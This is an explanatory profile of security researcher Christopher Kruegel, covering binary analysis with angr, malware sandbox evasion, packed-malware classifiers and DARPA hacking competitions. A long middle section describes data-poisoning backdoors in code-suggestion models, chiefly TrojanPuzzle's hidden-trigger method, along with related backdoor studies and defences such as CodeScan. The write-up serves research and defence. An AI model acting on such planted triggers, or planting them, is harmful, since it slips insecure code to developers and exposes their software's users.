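# Christopher Kruegel on AI, program analysis and the poisoning of code models

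## Kruegel's career, program analysis and malware detection

Christopher Kruegel is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), who works on computer security. His main subject is software that examines other software, either to tell whether a program is malicious or to find flaws that an attacker could use. He co-founded Lastline, which sold malware detection. He and Giovanni Vigna, another UCSB professor, are faculty leads of Shellphish, a hacking team that formed at the university in 2005.

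Kruegel's work bears on AI risk in two ways. Shellphish has built two systems that find and repair software flaws without human intervention, and attackers also need to find flaws. Kruegel was also one of the researchers on TrojanPuzzle, which tested whether someone who tampers with the training data of a code-writing model can make it suggest insecure code. He now spends a good deal of his time on AI. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists him in the leadership of ACTION, a research institute where his projects concern "intelligent agents" for security, and dblp's bibliography, *Christopher Krügel*, includes a 2026 preprint on using several AI agents to help detect vulnerabilities. But he has spent most of his career on program analysis, an older field concerned with working out automatically what a program can do.

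Kruegel finished a doctorate at the Technical University of Vienna in 2002 and came to UCSB that autumn as a postdoc for a little over a year. He returned to Vienna as an assistant professor, joined the UCSB faculty in October 2007 and became a full professor in 2013. These dates come from a copy of his *Curriculum Vitae* from around 2023, which also lists 263 peer-reviewed publications. He wrote most of the recent ones with Vigna, since the two work together in UCSB's Security Lab. Junior researchers are usually listed first on these papers, and it is rarely right to credit Kruegel alone with building or discovering something.

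Kruegel was Lastline's chief scientist from 2012, chief executive from May 2016 to September 2018, and then chief product officer until the software company VMware bought Lastline in 2020. He moved to VMware as vice president of security services while on leave from the university, according to RSA Conference's *Christopher Kruegel*. His web page, *Christopher Kruegel*, lists the UCSB professorship as his current post.

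### Finding a flaw automatically

Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *(State of) The Art of War*, give an example of a flaw that appears only when a four-byte number entered by the user equals a value written into the code, 825,457,031. When the number matches, the program copies 100 bytes into a space that holds 32. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker can sometimes use one to take control of the machine.

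Static analysis reads the code without running it. It can spot the oversized copy however unlikely the triggering number is. But it works with approximations of the program's values, so it raises false alarms. It also reports a location in the code without providing an input that triggers the failure. The same example contains a second copy, whose length is the user's number. This copy runs only if the number is below 100, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 15 and leaves remainder 6 when divided by 11. Only 17 meets these conditions, and 17 bytes fit easily. A static analyser that tracks too little about the number will flag this harmless copy along with the dangerous one.

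Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does. Any crash it finds is real and comes with the input that caused it, but choosing inputs is difficult. Fuzzing generates them in bulk, and each random try has a 1 in 2<sup>32</sup> chance (about 1 in 4.3 billion) of passing the four-byte check. At a thousand tries a second, going through every possible number takes about fifty days. Better fuzzers, such as the widely used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), keep the inputs that reach new code and vary those. This helps a great deal with many programs but hardly at all here, because a number with three correct bytes reaches no more code than a number with none.

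Symbolic execution follows the program with an unknown, *x*, in place of the number. At the comparison it splits into two paths, one where *x* equals 825,457,031 and one where it does not. The first path leads to the failure, so the analyser hands its condition to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver returns the number after one query instead of billions of guesses.

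Symbolic execution works poorly when a program branches often. The third part of the example goes through 100 characters, counts how many are the letter Z, and overflows if there are between 8 and 16. Each character can be a Z or not, which makes 2<sup>100</sup> paths, more than 10<sup>30</sup>. That is too many for symbolic execution to explore, but a fuzzer should find a suitable string by chance.

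### angr

The Security Lab's best-known tool for this kind of work is angr, an open-source framework that analyzes compiled programs without needing their source code. It loads the program and the libraries it depends on, then translates the machine code into an intermediate language so that the same analyses work on several processor families. Another component records the program's state (registers, memory, open files) and computes how each block of code changes it. The recorded values can be ordinary numbers, ranges, or unknowns. For unknowns, angr collects the conditions along each path and passes them to the constraint solver Z3.

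A demonstration on angr's project site uses a small login program with a backdoor password that works for any user. A few lines of Python direct angr to search for an input that leads to the "accepted" function, and the input it finds contains the password, SOSNEAKY. The same method works on dormant malware. Portland State University's *Symbolic Execution with angr*, a 2026 course page, describes solving for the date, file name or server reply that triggers a hidden payload.

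The 2016 paper that presented angr has eleven authors. Yan Shoshitaishvili and Ruoyu Wang are listed first, and Kruegel and Vigna last, the usual place for senior researchers. The paper does not list who did which part of the engineering. Before most other analyses can start, angr has to map which blocks of code can lead to which. Its method for doing so builds partly on a 2004 paper about disassembling obfuscated programs, with Kruegel as first author.

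The 2016 paper also compared techniques. Researchers had tended to publish each technique with its own prototype and test programs, and many prototypes never became public, so nobody could say with confidence which technique worked best. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues rebuilt the main techniques on angr and ran them for up to 24 hours on programs that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had written with known flaws for its Cyber Grand Challenge.

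| Technique | Real flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution | 16 | 0 |
| Symbolic execution, with and without merging of similar paths | 23 | 0 |
| Fuzzing with AFL | 68 | 0 |
| Fuzzing with symbolic execution as a helper | 77 | 0 |
| Static analysis of possible values | 27 | 130 |
| Symbolic execution of single functions, out of context | 25 | 346 |

Fuzzing, the cruder method, found about three times as many flaws as symbolic execution at its best. This surprised the researchers because academic work had been favoring symbolic execution. Symbolic execution mostly found flaws on short paths, and its test inputs covered an average of 330 blocks of code per program, compared with 689 for fuzzing. Driller, which combines the two methods, found the most flaws. It runs the fuzzer AFL until AFL stops making progress, then uses angr to find an input that gets past a condition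 AFL could not, and gives AFL that input to vary. Driller found nine flaws in addition to the 68 that AFL found alone.

Symbolic execution lost even though DARPA's programs were easier for it than ordinary software. They ran on a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls, while Linux has more than three hundred, and symbolic execution has to model every one. But some of the gap may be due to differences in engineering, because AFL was an established tool from outside the lab, while everything else in the comparison was the lab's own reimplementation, nearly all in Python.

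A crash also doesn't always lead to a working attack. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tried to turn crashes into exploits automatically and succeeded with 4 of 126 programs. This was partly because many of the flaws were of a kind that modern systems make harmless, since this stage of DARPA's competition required only crashes. But the researchers also judged the exploitation methods of the day "fairly basic".

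### Malware sandboxes and evasion

A malicious program poses a different problem from a flawed one because its author wants the analysis to fail. Volume is also a problem. By the late 2010s VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus products, was analysing over 680,000 new samples a day. The standard automated solution is a malware sandbox, an isolated machine that opens a suspicious file and records its behaviour, such as which files it changes, which servers it contacts and whether it tampers with the system. The verdict is then based on this behaviour, which is harder to disguise than the file's bytes.

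Malware authors respond by making the program check where it is running. It may look for traces of a virtual machine or a debugger, or wait until the analysis has probably ended. If it finds signs of a sandbox, it does nothing harmful, and the sandbox records it as harmless. Lastline (2017) cited an analysis by NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, in which about three in four pieces of malware in circulation used at least one technique to evade detection.

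Kruegel had worked on both malware analysis and emulator detection before Lastline existed. His list of awards includes one in 2006 for a paper on TTAnalyze, a tool for analysing malware, and one in 2007 for a paper called *Detecting System Emulators*. Lastline (2016) named Kruegel, Vigna and Engin Kirda of Northeastern University as long-time leaders of research teams in the field.

Lastline used full-system emulation to counter evasion. An emulator imitates an entire computer in software, including the processor. The monitoring tools run outside the imitated computer, so they leave no monitoring program inside for malware to find, and they can follow each instruction as it executes. A virtual machine is faster because it runs most instructions directly on the real processor, but less of its activity is visible from outside. Lastline called its approach superior to the alternatives. Malware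 may still detect an emulator, as the subject of the 2007 paper implies, because an imitation processor can differ from a real one in small ways that a program can test for.

The company's main evidence was a "100% detection" result from NSS Labs. NSS Labs (2016) tested nine products from seven vendors against infections that arrived by web, by email, or while a computer was away from the office network. The testers discarded every attack that leading antivirus products detected, leaving only unknown and highly evasive ones, and tried more than 100 evasion techniques on each product. Overall scores ranged from 86.5% to 100%, and false alarms from zero to 2.63% of traffic. Lastline's product detected everything and raised no false alarms, as Lastline (2016) announced.

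NSS Labs also gave a Cisco product a detection rating of 100.0% that year, and Cisco reported the result under the title *And why 100% detection is grossly misleading*. According to the chief executive of NSS Labs, Lastline stood out because it combined full detection with zero false alarms. The test used only hundreds of samples, however. A product that catches 300 out of 300 could still miss about 1% of similar malware, and an attacker who studies the product first will send malware that differs from the samples.

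The following year NSS Labs (2017) added new evasion techniques and found that most products could not stop all of them, while Lastline again reported 100%. NSS Labs took no payment for that test, according to its *Publication & Research Library*. The 100% figure therefore comes from two tests by one laboratory, on two versions of one product. The results are decent evidence that the sandbox handled the evasion techniques of 2016 and 2017, but they do not establish a general detection rate.

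### Packed programs and static classifiers

Running every file in a sandbox takes a lot of computing, and some of Lastline's competitors had skipped this step. They sold "AI" products that judged a file from static features alone (its headers, the libraries it uses, and the strings and byte sequences inside it). Packing should defeat such products, because a packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the original in memory when it runs. Inspecting the packed file therefore reveals little of the original code. Yet vendors and academics were reporting good detection rates. Many experts suspected that the classifiers had merely learned to detect packing, which is more common in malware than in harmless software.

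Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues tested this in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, presented in February 2020, with Kruegel as the last of eight authors. One author worked at Lastline, and Kruegel was a senior executive there, so the team had a commercial interest in showing that static detection fails. They released their code and a dataset of 392,168 programs, so others can check the work.

They started with 50,724 Windows programs collected in the wild, of which 4,396 were harmless and unpacked, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 33,681 malicious and packed. To label the programs reliably, they compared verdicts from VirusTotal, a commercial sandbox and an existing research dataset, and discarded files on which these disagreed. They then ran the programs through nine real packers and one of their own, which produced another 341,444 files. From each file they extracted 56,543 static features.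 The reported results are for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, but neural networks and other methods behaved similarly.

The suspicion about packing was correct for a carelessly trained classifier. When the harmless training files were all unpacked and the malicious ones all packed, the classifier wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones. A harsher experiment used four packers for the harmless training files and the other five for the malicious ones, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far worse than random guessing, so the classifier had learned to recognize the packers and almost nothing else.

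The classifier did surprisingly well when it was trained on harmless and malicious files that had gone through the same packers in equal proportions. It wrongly flagged 12.2% of harmless files and missed 11.2% of malicious ones, even with no unpacked programs in its training set. Packers evidently leave traces of the original program. Many keep a header that records which compiler built it, and for files packed with Themida, a commercial packer, that header alone gave 89% accuracy. Such traces correlate with malice in a particular collection of files but do not show what a program does.

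Aghakhani and colleagues then tested whether the traces hold up outside the laboratory. They left one packer at a time out of the training set and tested the classifier on it. The false alarm rate was between about 5% and 17% for six of the nine packers, and 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. A classifier trained on all nine missed about 42% of the packed malware from the wild, which matters because malware authors often write their own packers. The researchers also tested their own packer, which encrypts the whole program. When they removed file size and a measure of randomness and chose the remaining features from a balanced sample, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

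They also attacked a well-trained classifier directly. They took 2,494 malicious files it had detected and added byte sequences and strings typical of harmless programs, without changing what the files did. With 34 such additions on average, 2,483 of the files evaded detection.

Commercial products did no better. In February 2019 the team submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs per packer to VirusTotal and looked at six engines that relied on machine learning and static features. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files. They flagged malicious files at almost the same rates. One engine, for example, flagged 81.5% of the harmless programs packed with PELock and 81.7% of the malicious ones.

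The study covers only Windows programs, using files mostly from 2017 and engines from early 2019, and the researchers did not examine how well classifiers keep working as malware changes. They recommended combining static and dynamic analysis. Later research across hundreds of malware families only weakly supports this: static features were more accurate than dynamic ones, adding dynamic features helped little, and packing did not correlate with accuracy. Both sets of findings can be true, because an average over a large collection may not reveal poor results on particular kinds of files. The 2020 classifier also did fairly well on packers included in its training, but it did poorly on unfamiliar packers and on files altered to fool it.

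The study also raised a concern about training data. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 Windows 10 system files with Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal, where more than ten products flagged 564 of them as malicious. Many researchers take their training labels from VirusTotal, so harmless packed files can enter a training set labeled as malware. A classifier trained on those files may then supply labels for training another classifier.

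## Controlled experiments: poisoning code-suggestion models

VirusTotal's false alarms on packed Windows files were an accident, but an attacker can also deliberately plant material in a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. This is called data poisoning. Code-suggestion models, which propose the next lines of a program to a developer, are an obvious target because they learn from huge amounts of public code that anyone can publish and nobody has vetted closely.

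Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested how well an attacker could hide the planted material in *TROJANPUZZLE*. Hojjat Aghakhani, who also led the packed-malware study, did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. Kruegel is the sixth of ten authors. Three were at UCSB, six at Microsoft and one at the University of Virginia, and the paper does not list who did which part. The team presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024, and the published version differs from a January 2023 preprint.

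Aghakhani, Kruegel and Vigna had worked on poisoning before. Their Bullseye Polytope attack (2021) targeted image classifiers, using altered training images with correct labels. VenoMave (2023), which they developed with researchers at other institutions, targeted speech recognition.

In the TrojanPuzzle experiments, the attacker wants a developer to release software that contains a particular piece of insecure code, the payload. The attacker wants the model to suggest the payload only in a certain context, the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker can plant some files in the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adapts a general model to a narrower task, but does not need to know how the model works inside. The researchers also assume that the developer accepts suggestions without much checking, citing an experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues in which people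 with a code-suggestion model wrote more insecure code than people without one.

Their running example is a developer building a web application with Flask, a Python framework, who has reached the line that turns a template into a finished page. An unpoisoned model usually suggests Flask's own rendering function, which neutralises any HTML a visitor has typed in. A poisoned model suggests calling the underlying template engine, Jinja2, directly. Both lines are valid code and look reasonable, but the direct call does not neutralise the HTML. This allows cross-site scripting, in which an attacker submits a script that runs in other visitors' browsers and can, for example, steal their cookies.

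### Three ways to plant the payload

Roei Schuster and colleagues developed the most direct attack in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020). The attacker collects real files that contain a safe call, replaces it with an insecure one and publishes the altered files. A model trained on enough of these files learns to associate the context with the insecure call. Schuster and colleagues used this attack to make two autocompletion systems recommend a weak encryption mode, and showed that an attacker could target particular users.

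Aghakhani and colleagues call this attack Simple. Its weakness is that the insecure code appears openly in the training data, where static analysis can find it. Semgrep, a static analysis tool, already had a rule for the Jinja2 call, which flagged every poisoned file.

Covert, the first of the two new attacks, moves the poisoned code into comments or docstrings, the blocks of explanatory text in Python programs. Static analysers usually skip this text because it never runs, but a language model trains on it like any other text. The attacker has to move the whole file into the docstring, because if only the payload were there, the model would learn to suggest it only inside docstrings. A defender can still find the payload by searching the raw text for it.

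TrojanPuzzle also gets around the text search. The attacker chooses a suspicious word in the payload and leaves it out of the poisoned files. The word must be one that developers will already have in their code when they ask for a suggestion. In the Flask example, the word is "render", which is part of the insecure call and also appears in the import line near the top of most relevant files. The attacker makes several copies of each poisoned file, each with a different random word in both places.

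| File | Import line contains | Rendering line |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned copy 1 | random word A | insecure call with A |
| Poisoned copy 2 | random word B | insecure call with B |
| Poisoned copy 3 | random word C | insecure call with C |
| Developer's own file | the real word | model suggests the insecure call with the real word |

From these copies the model learns to take whatever word is in the import line and put it into the call. Transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, are good at this kind of copying. When the developer's own file supplies the real word, the model produces a complete insecure call that none of the poisoned files contained.

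### What the experiments found

Aghakhani and colleagues attacked the 350-million- and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, a family of openly released models from Salesforce. They collected 614,901 Python files from 18,310 public repositories and fine-tuned each model on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. The poisoned set consisted of 16 copies of each of ten files. They duplicated the Simple and Covert files in the same way to keep the comparison fair, although a real attacker would probably do better with more variety.

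They ran every attack for four kinds of vulnerability: cross-site scripting, path traversal (a visitor can fetch files from outside the intended folder), unsafe loading of untrusted data, and SQL injection (a visitor can slip commands into a database query). For each kind, they set aside 40 real files, cut each one off just before the security-relevant line, and had the model continue from there.

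A code-suggestion model's output is partly random, so it can continue the same file in many ways. The researchers generated 50 suggestions per prompt. The success rate "at 10" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the first ten suggestions contained the exact payload. They repeated this at three levels of randomness and reported the highest rate. Researchers commonly score code models this way, but the rate can overstate how often a developer who sees a single suggestion would get the payload. A rate of 20% at 10 could mean that the payload appears in anywhere from 2% to 20% of single suggestions.

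| Average success rate | Simple | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 10 suggestions | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| Smaller model, 50 suggestions | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
| Smaller model, twice the fine-tuning data, 10 suggestions | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |
| Larger model, 10 suggestions | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

These figures average the results for the four vulnerabilities after one, two and three passes through the data. Covert did about as well as Simple, so hiding the code in docstrings barely weakened the attack. TrojanPuzzle worked about half as often. Models also write insecure code without any poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the path traversal payload for 12.5% of prompts at 10 and the SQL payload for 2.5%, but never produced the other two. That averages to 3.75% across the four vulnerabilities, which is the fairest baseline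 for TrojanPuzzle's 20.42%.

Results also varied widely between vulnerabilities. Cross-site scripting, the running example, was the hardest case for all three attacks, while TrojanPuzzle reached 55% at 10 for path traversal. The researchers suspect this is because the Jinja2 payload is rare. It occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories, whereas the path traversal payload occurred 504 times. If they are right, an attacker can make a model suggest a common mistake much more easily than an unusual one.

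Longer training did not help the attacker, which surprised the researchers. In the path traversal trial, TrojanPuzzle's success rate at 10 fell from over half to 17.5% after ten passes through the poisoned data. In earlier work on image classifiers, by contrast, models had fit the poison more closely as training went on.

Ordinary quality checks would probably not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models predicted normal code about as well as clean ones. After three passes of fine-tuning, the smaller poisoned models solved 14.63% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems within 50 attempts, compared with 17.68% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The original model scored 14.59%, so a buyer comparing it with a poisoned model would see no damage. The larger poisoned models did slightly better than their clean counterpart, at about 34% against 31.71%.

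An attacker can narrow the trigger further. In one path traversal experiment, the researchers gave the poisoned files a line naming a particular author and also included the safe originals. After one pass, the three attacks succeeded on an average of 80.83% of prompts containing that line, with 50 suggestions per prompt. After three passes, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell to 45%, while Simple's stayed at 75%.

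### From small models to real assistants

The success of a poisoning attack may not depend on the share of training files that are poisoned. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning data but kept the same 160 poisoned files, TrojanPuzzle's success rate barely changed and the other two attacks lost only a few points. Tripling the data in the path traversal trial made no significant difference either. This matters for commercial assistants, which use far larger models and far more data than these experiments did. If an attacker always had to poison 0.2% of the training files, poisoning a commercial assistant would take an enormous amount of code.

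Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

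The team saw the same result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results weaken the objection that TrojanPuzzle worked only because the fine-tuning set was small, but they don't rule it out, because gibberish is easy to teach. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. TrojanPuzzle's copying rule is presumably harder to learn than an ordinary code backdoor, since the attack worked half as often as Simple. A backdoor also may not survive the rest of a model's training. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training,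 and in a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

The attacker also has to get the files into the training set. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, more than the number of documents. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible route, in which the attacker publishes a repository and artificially inflates its popularity so that model builders collect it. In the TrojanPuzzle experiments, the researchers skipped this step and placed the poisoned files in the data themselves.

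TrojanPuzzle has a further requirement of its own: the developer's file must contain the missing word. Such a word was present in 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting, 92% for unsafe data loading and 87.5% for path traversal, but only 37% for SQL injection, where the hidden part was a pair of quotation marks. Some vulnerabilities have no suitable word to hide. When Yan and colleagues rebuilt the attack to test a defence, they had to leave it out for a flaw involving network connections because the context and the payload had no word in common.

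The conference reviewers also raised this problem, and the published paper includes their concerns and the replies. They had asked for an example of improper input validation, a broad category of flaw, and did not get one. Aghakhani and colleagues conceded that the attack is not universal but gave another reason for the missing example. They had used only real code and could not find any with a suitable context, whereas an attacker could write some. The reviewers also worried that the low success rate made the attack less practical. Aghakhani and colleagues agreed, and predicted that stronger attacks would follow.

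*Poison with Style* (2026) describes an attack on a model built on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer code model, in which the prompt's formatting is the trigger. For improper input validation, the category the reviewers had asked about, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 5.8% without it. The original model's rate was 3.4%. The 90.9% is a share of individual outputs, and it is far above any of the TrojanPuzzle averages, even though those gave the attacker ten chances per prompt. The attack was less effective for SQL injection, where it raised the share of vulnerable code from 10.4% to 67.2%.

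### Defences

TrojanPuzzle hides its payload only in the training data. The developer still receives the complete insecure call, and a static analyser that finds nothing in the poisoned files can flag it in the finished program. Yan and colleagues consider conventional static analysis sufficient to recognise the payloads of Simple, Covert and TrojanPuzzle. Aghakhani and colleagues left such scanning out of their discussion of defences because a poisoned model need not suggest insecure code. A cloud company could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's. That is a fair point about poisoning in general, but all the payloads they tested were security flaws, and a team that scans its code before release would have a good chance of catching them.

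CodeBreaker, a 2024 attack by an overlapping group of researchers, uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that static analysers, and GPT-4 itself, fail to recognise it as insecure. This disguise may not keep working against newer models. When Yan and colleagues asked models to look for flaws in code disguised this way, GPT-4 identified 12% of the samples and GPT-5 mini about 95%. Those samples contained complete flaws, however, so the result does not show that a language model would detect TrojanPuzzle's training files, where part of the payload is missing.

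Cleaning the training data is harder than checking the output. A defender could remove near-duplicates, which would catch TrojanPuzzle's 16 similar copies, but Aghakhani and colleagues argued that an attacker could make the copies look less alike. Other methods search for training examples that produce unusual activity inside the model. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports tests of two such methods, along with static analysis, on three code models. The attack replaced secure code with vulnerable equivalents and used no explicit trigger. Neither method isolated the poisoned examples, and static analysis missed some and raised false alarms.

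Aghakhani and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models after training. They used fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data and then trains the model further on that data. They removed 4% of the neurons and trained for ten passes on 10,000 clean files. In the path traversal trial, TrojanPuzzle's success rate at 10 fell from 55% to 25%, and Simple's from 80% to 55%, with some loss of general performance. The method depends on having clean data. When the researchers included ten poisoned files among the 10,000, three passes did not reduce TrojanPuzzle's success rate, though ten passes still reduced it to 25%.

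CodeScan, a defence by Yan and colleagues, needs no access to the training data or the model's internals. A poisoned model, given the first word of its payload, tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. CodeScan therefore goes through a vocabulary, adds each entry to 20 harmless prompts, and checks whether the continuations share a structure. Harmless code is often repetitive too, so CodeScan then uses GPT-5 mini to judge whether the shared part contains a vulnerability.

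The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models, most with 7 billion parameters and the largest with 34 billion. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, it flagged every poisoned one and wrongly flagged two of 27 clean ones. In a test where CodeScan was given the first word of the payload, it failed to recover the rest for only two models, both poisoned with TrojanPuzzle. The harmless prompts lacked the hidden word, so these models wrote the insecure call with a gap, which is not valid code. Several other TrojanPuzzle models filled the gap correctly without help from the prompt. The researchers guess that ordinary training had given these models a strong enough tendency to write valid code that they supplied the missing word.

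A defender using CodeScan has to decide in advance which vulnerabilities to look for and supply suitable prompts for each. Attackers can also try to avoid detection by using several versions of a payload. When the researchers trained one model on three versions of the same payload, CodeScan found two and missed the third. But the third was hardly any use to an attacker, since it appeared for only two of 20 prompts, even with five suggestions per prompt.

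## Competitions: Mechanical Phish and ARTIPHISHELL

In the poisoning experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues chose the vulnerabilities, planted the files and scored the results themselves, which let them compare techniques but also skip hard steps, such as getting a poisoned file into a real company's training data. In a competition, outsiders choose the targets and score the results, and a system has to do the whole job unattended. Team Atlanta, which won the more recent of the two competitions described here, wrote that the long real-time format demanded "extreme engineering reliability", which laboratory tests rarely measure.

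The drawback is that scores are hard to interpret. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied that competition in detail in *SoK* and concluded that a low score could mean weak techniques, an outage or a poor strategy. They could not determine which from the competition's records.

Shellphish entered two DARPA competitions with cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software flaws without human intervention. Mechanical Phish competed in 2016 and ARTIPHISHELL in 2025.

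### Mechanical Phish

In August 2016, seven machines competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Each defended its own copies of a set of programs while attacking the other teams' copies. DARPA had simplified the environment to make this feasible. The programs communicated through text and ran on DECREE, the stripped-down operating system with seven system calls. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) explains that these calls only let a program read, write, wait for input, manage memory, get random numbers and exit. The programs were still varied, and included text-based games, web servers and design software.

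Mechanical Phish used Driller, the lab's combination of AFL and angr, to look for flaws. When AFL gets stuck, Driller takes an input AFL has already found and follows its path through the program. At each condition on that path, Driller checks whether any of AFL's inputs has taken the other branch. If none has, it uses the constraint solver to look for one that would. Because Driller follows one known path at a time, it avoids most of the branching that overwhelms symbolic execution.

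In the lab's tests on 126 programs from the competition's qualifying round, Driller found flaws in 77, nine more than AFL alone, a gain of 13%. Neither tool found flaws in the other 49, but Driller's total equalled that of the best team in the round, according to the 2016 paper on Driller, with Nick Stephens as first author and Kruegel and Vigna last.

In the final, a machine had to show that it could take control of a rival's program or read secret data from its memory; crashing the program was not enough. Mechanical Phish started from an input that caused a crash and used symbolic execution to work out whether some variation of that input would do either. The lab had found in its 2016 comparison that often no variation would.

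Mechanical Phish had no source code, so it patched the machine code directly. It mostly added general protections that make whole classes of attack harder, instead of fixing the specific bug. A team lost points if its patched program ran slowly or stopped working properly, so patching too freely was risky.

Mechanical Phish came third and won $750,000. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, came first. Shellphish released its system as open source in more than 30 repositories. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), published in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, is the team's own account of the project.

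### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran its next competition of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. The competition used real open-source software written in C and Java, and the organisers encouraged teams to use large language models, which did not exist in 2016. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

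The scored part of the final had 48 tasks based on 24 projects, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 tasks the systems searched a whole project, and in 32 they examined a recent change to one. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not just reproduce the answer from its training data.

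A system earned between 1 and 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates a flaw by making the program fail, and between 3 and 6 for a working patch. Both scores fell with time, so a system that proved and patched a flaw immediately got 8 points, while one that did both at the last minute got 4. A system could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether an alert from a static analyser was genuine. It could earn up to 7 points for a "bundle" that correctly linked the findings about one flaw, or lose up to 7 for a wrong link.

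Incorrect submissions reduced a team's total for each task. A team with 90% of its submissions correct lost almost nothing, one with 50% correct lost 6%, and one with 40% correct lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of correct submissions.

ARTIPHISHELL held each patch back for at least an hour, although early patches were worth more. If the value fell at a steady rate, an hour's delay lost a quarter of a point out of 6 in a twelve-hour task and half a point in a six-hour one. The delay gave the system time to find more inputs that triggered the same flaw. Crashes that look different can have one cause, so a team that patched each crash separately would submit many duplicates, which counted against it. ARTIPHISHELL instead worked out the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes it knew of, and submitted them starting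 with those that stopped the most. The organisers also tested each patch against the proofs from every team, so a patch that blocked only one route to a flaw could fail on a rival's input.

Teams did not need to delay their proofs in this way, because a duplicate proof did not count as an error. All seven submitted theirs as soon as they could.

### Who built ARTIPHISHELL

The Shellphish team for this competition came from UCSB, Arizona State University and Purdue University. Kruegel and Vigna guided the team, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025). Another UCSB page, *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*, credits the two professors with leading the university's part of the effort.

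Wil Gibbs, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, co-led the 25-person team, according to the university's *From hackademic to funded founder*. Three professors there, Adam Doupé, Fish Wang and Yan Shoshitaishvili, organised the Shellphish Support Syndicate, a small business that supports the team. They worked on the system with students and another colleague, Tiffany Bao, ASU News reported after the semifinal in *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024).

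Each university's account mostly covers its own people, but the accounts are compatible. Kruegel was a senior adviser and one of two leaders at UCSB, while students ran the project and did much of the engineering. He credited "the dozens of students who have been involved". None of these accounts attributes a particular component to him.

### How ARTIPHISHELL handles a flaw

A change to a file-reading program might make it copy too much data into memory, but only when a compressed field in the file has a certain form. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will nearly always corrupt the compressed data, so its inputs will rarely reach the faulty code.

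ARTIPHISHELL first looks for suspicious places in the code. It collects candidates from language models and from static analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep, then ranks them by a weighted vote. A place that several sources flag therefore ranks higher than a false alarm from one tool.

Meanwhile, ARTIPHISHELL runs fuzzers, starting from collections of test inputs gathered before the competition. Language models write short Python programs that generate inputs, and grammars that describe the structure of a valid file. They also mark values in the code that the fuzzer should treat as signs of progress, even when an input reaches no new code. No other finalist used a language model to mark such values. Marking them addresses the weakness that the four-byte check exposed in AFL, which treated a nearly correct guess the same as a wrong one.

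Another group of language-model agents tries to trigger the flaw deliberately. One agent works out an input that reaches the suspicious code, and a second modifies it until the program fails. They can read the code, see which parts an input reached and use a debugger. In the example, an agent could recognise the compression format and write a program that compresses the malformed field properly. The agents pass even their failed attempts to the fuzzers, which may modify one into an input that causes a crash. The fuzzers pass back inputs that reach the suspicious code without triggering the flaw.

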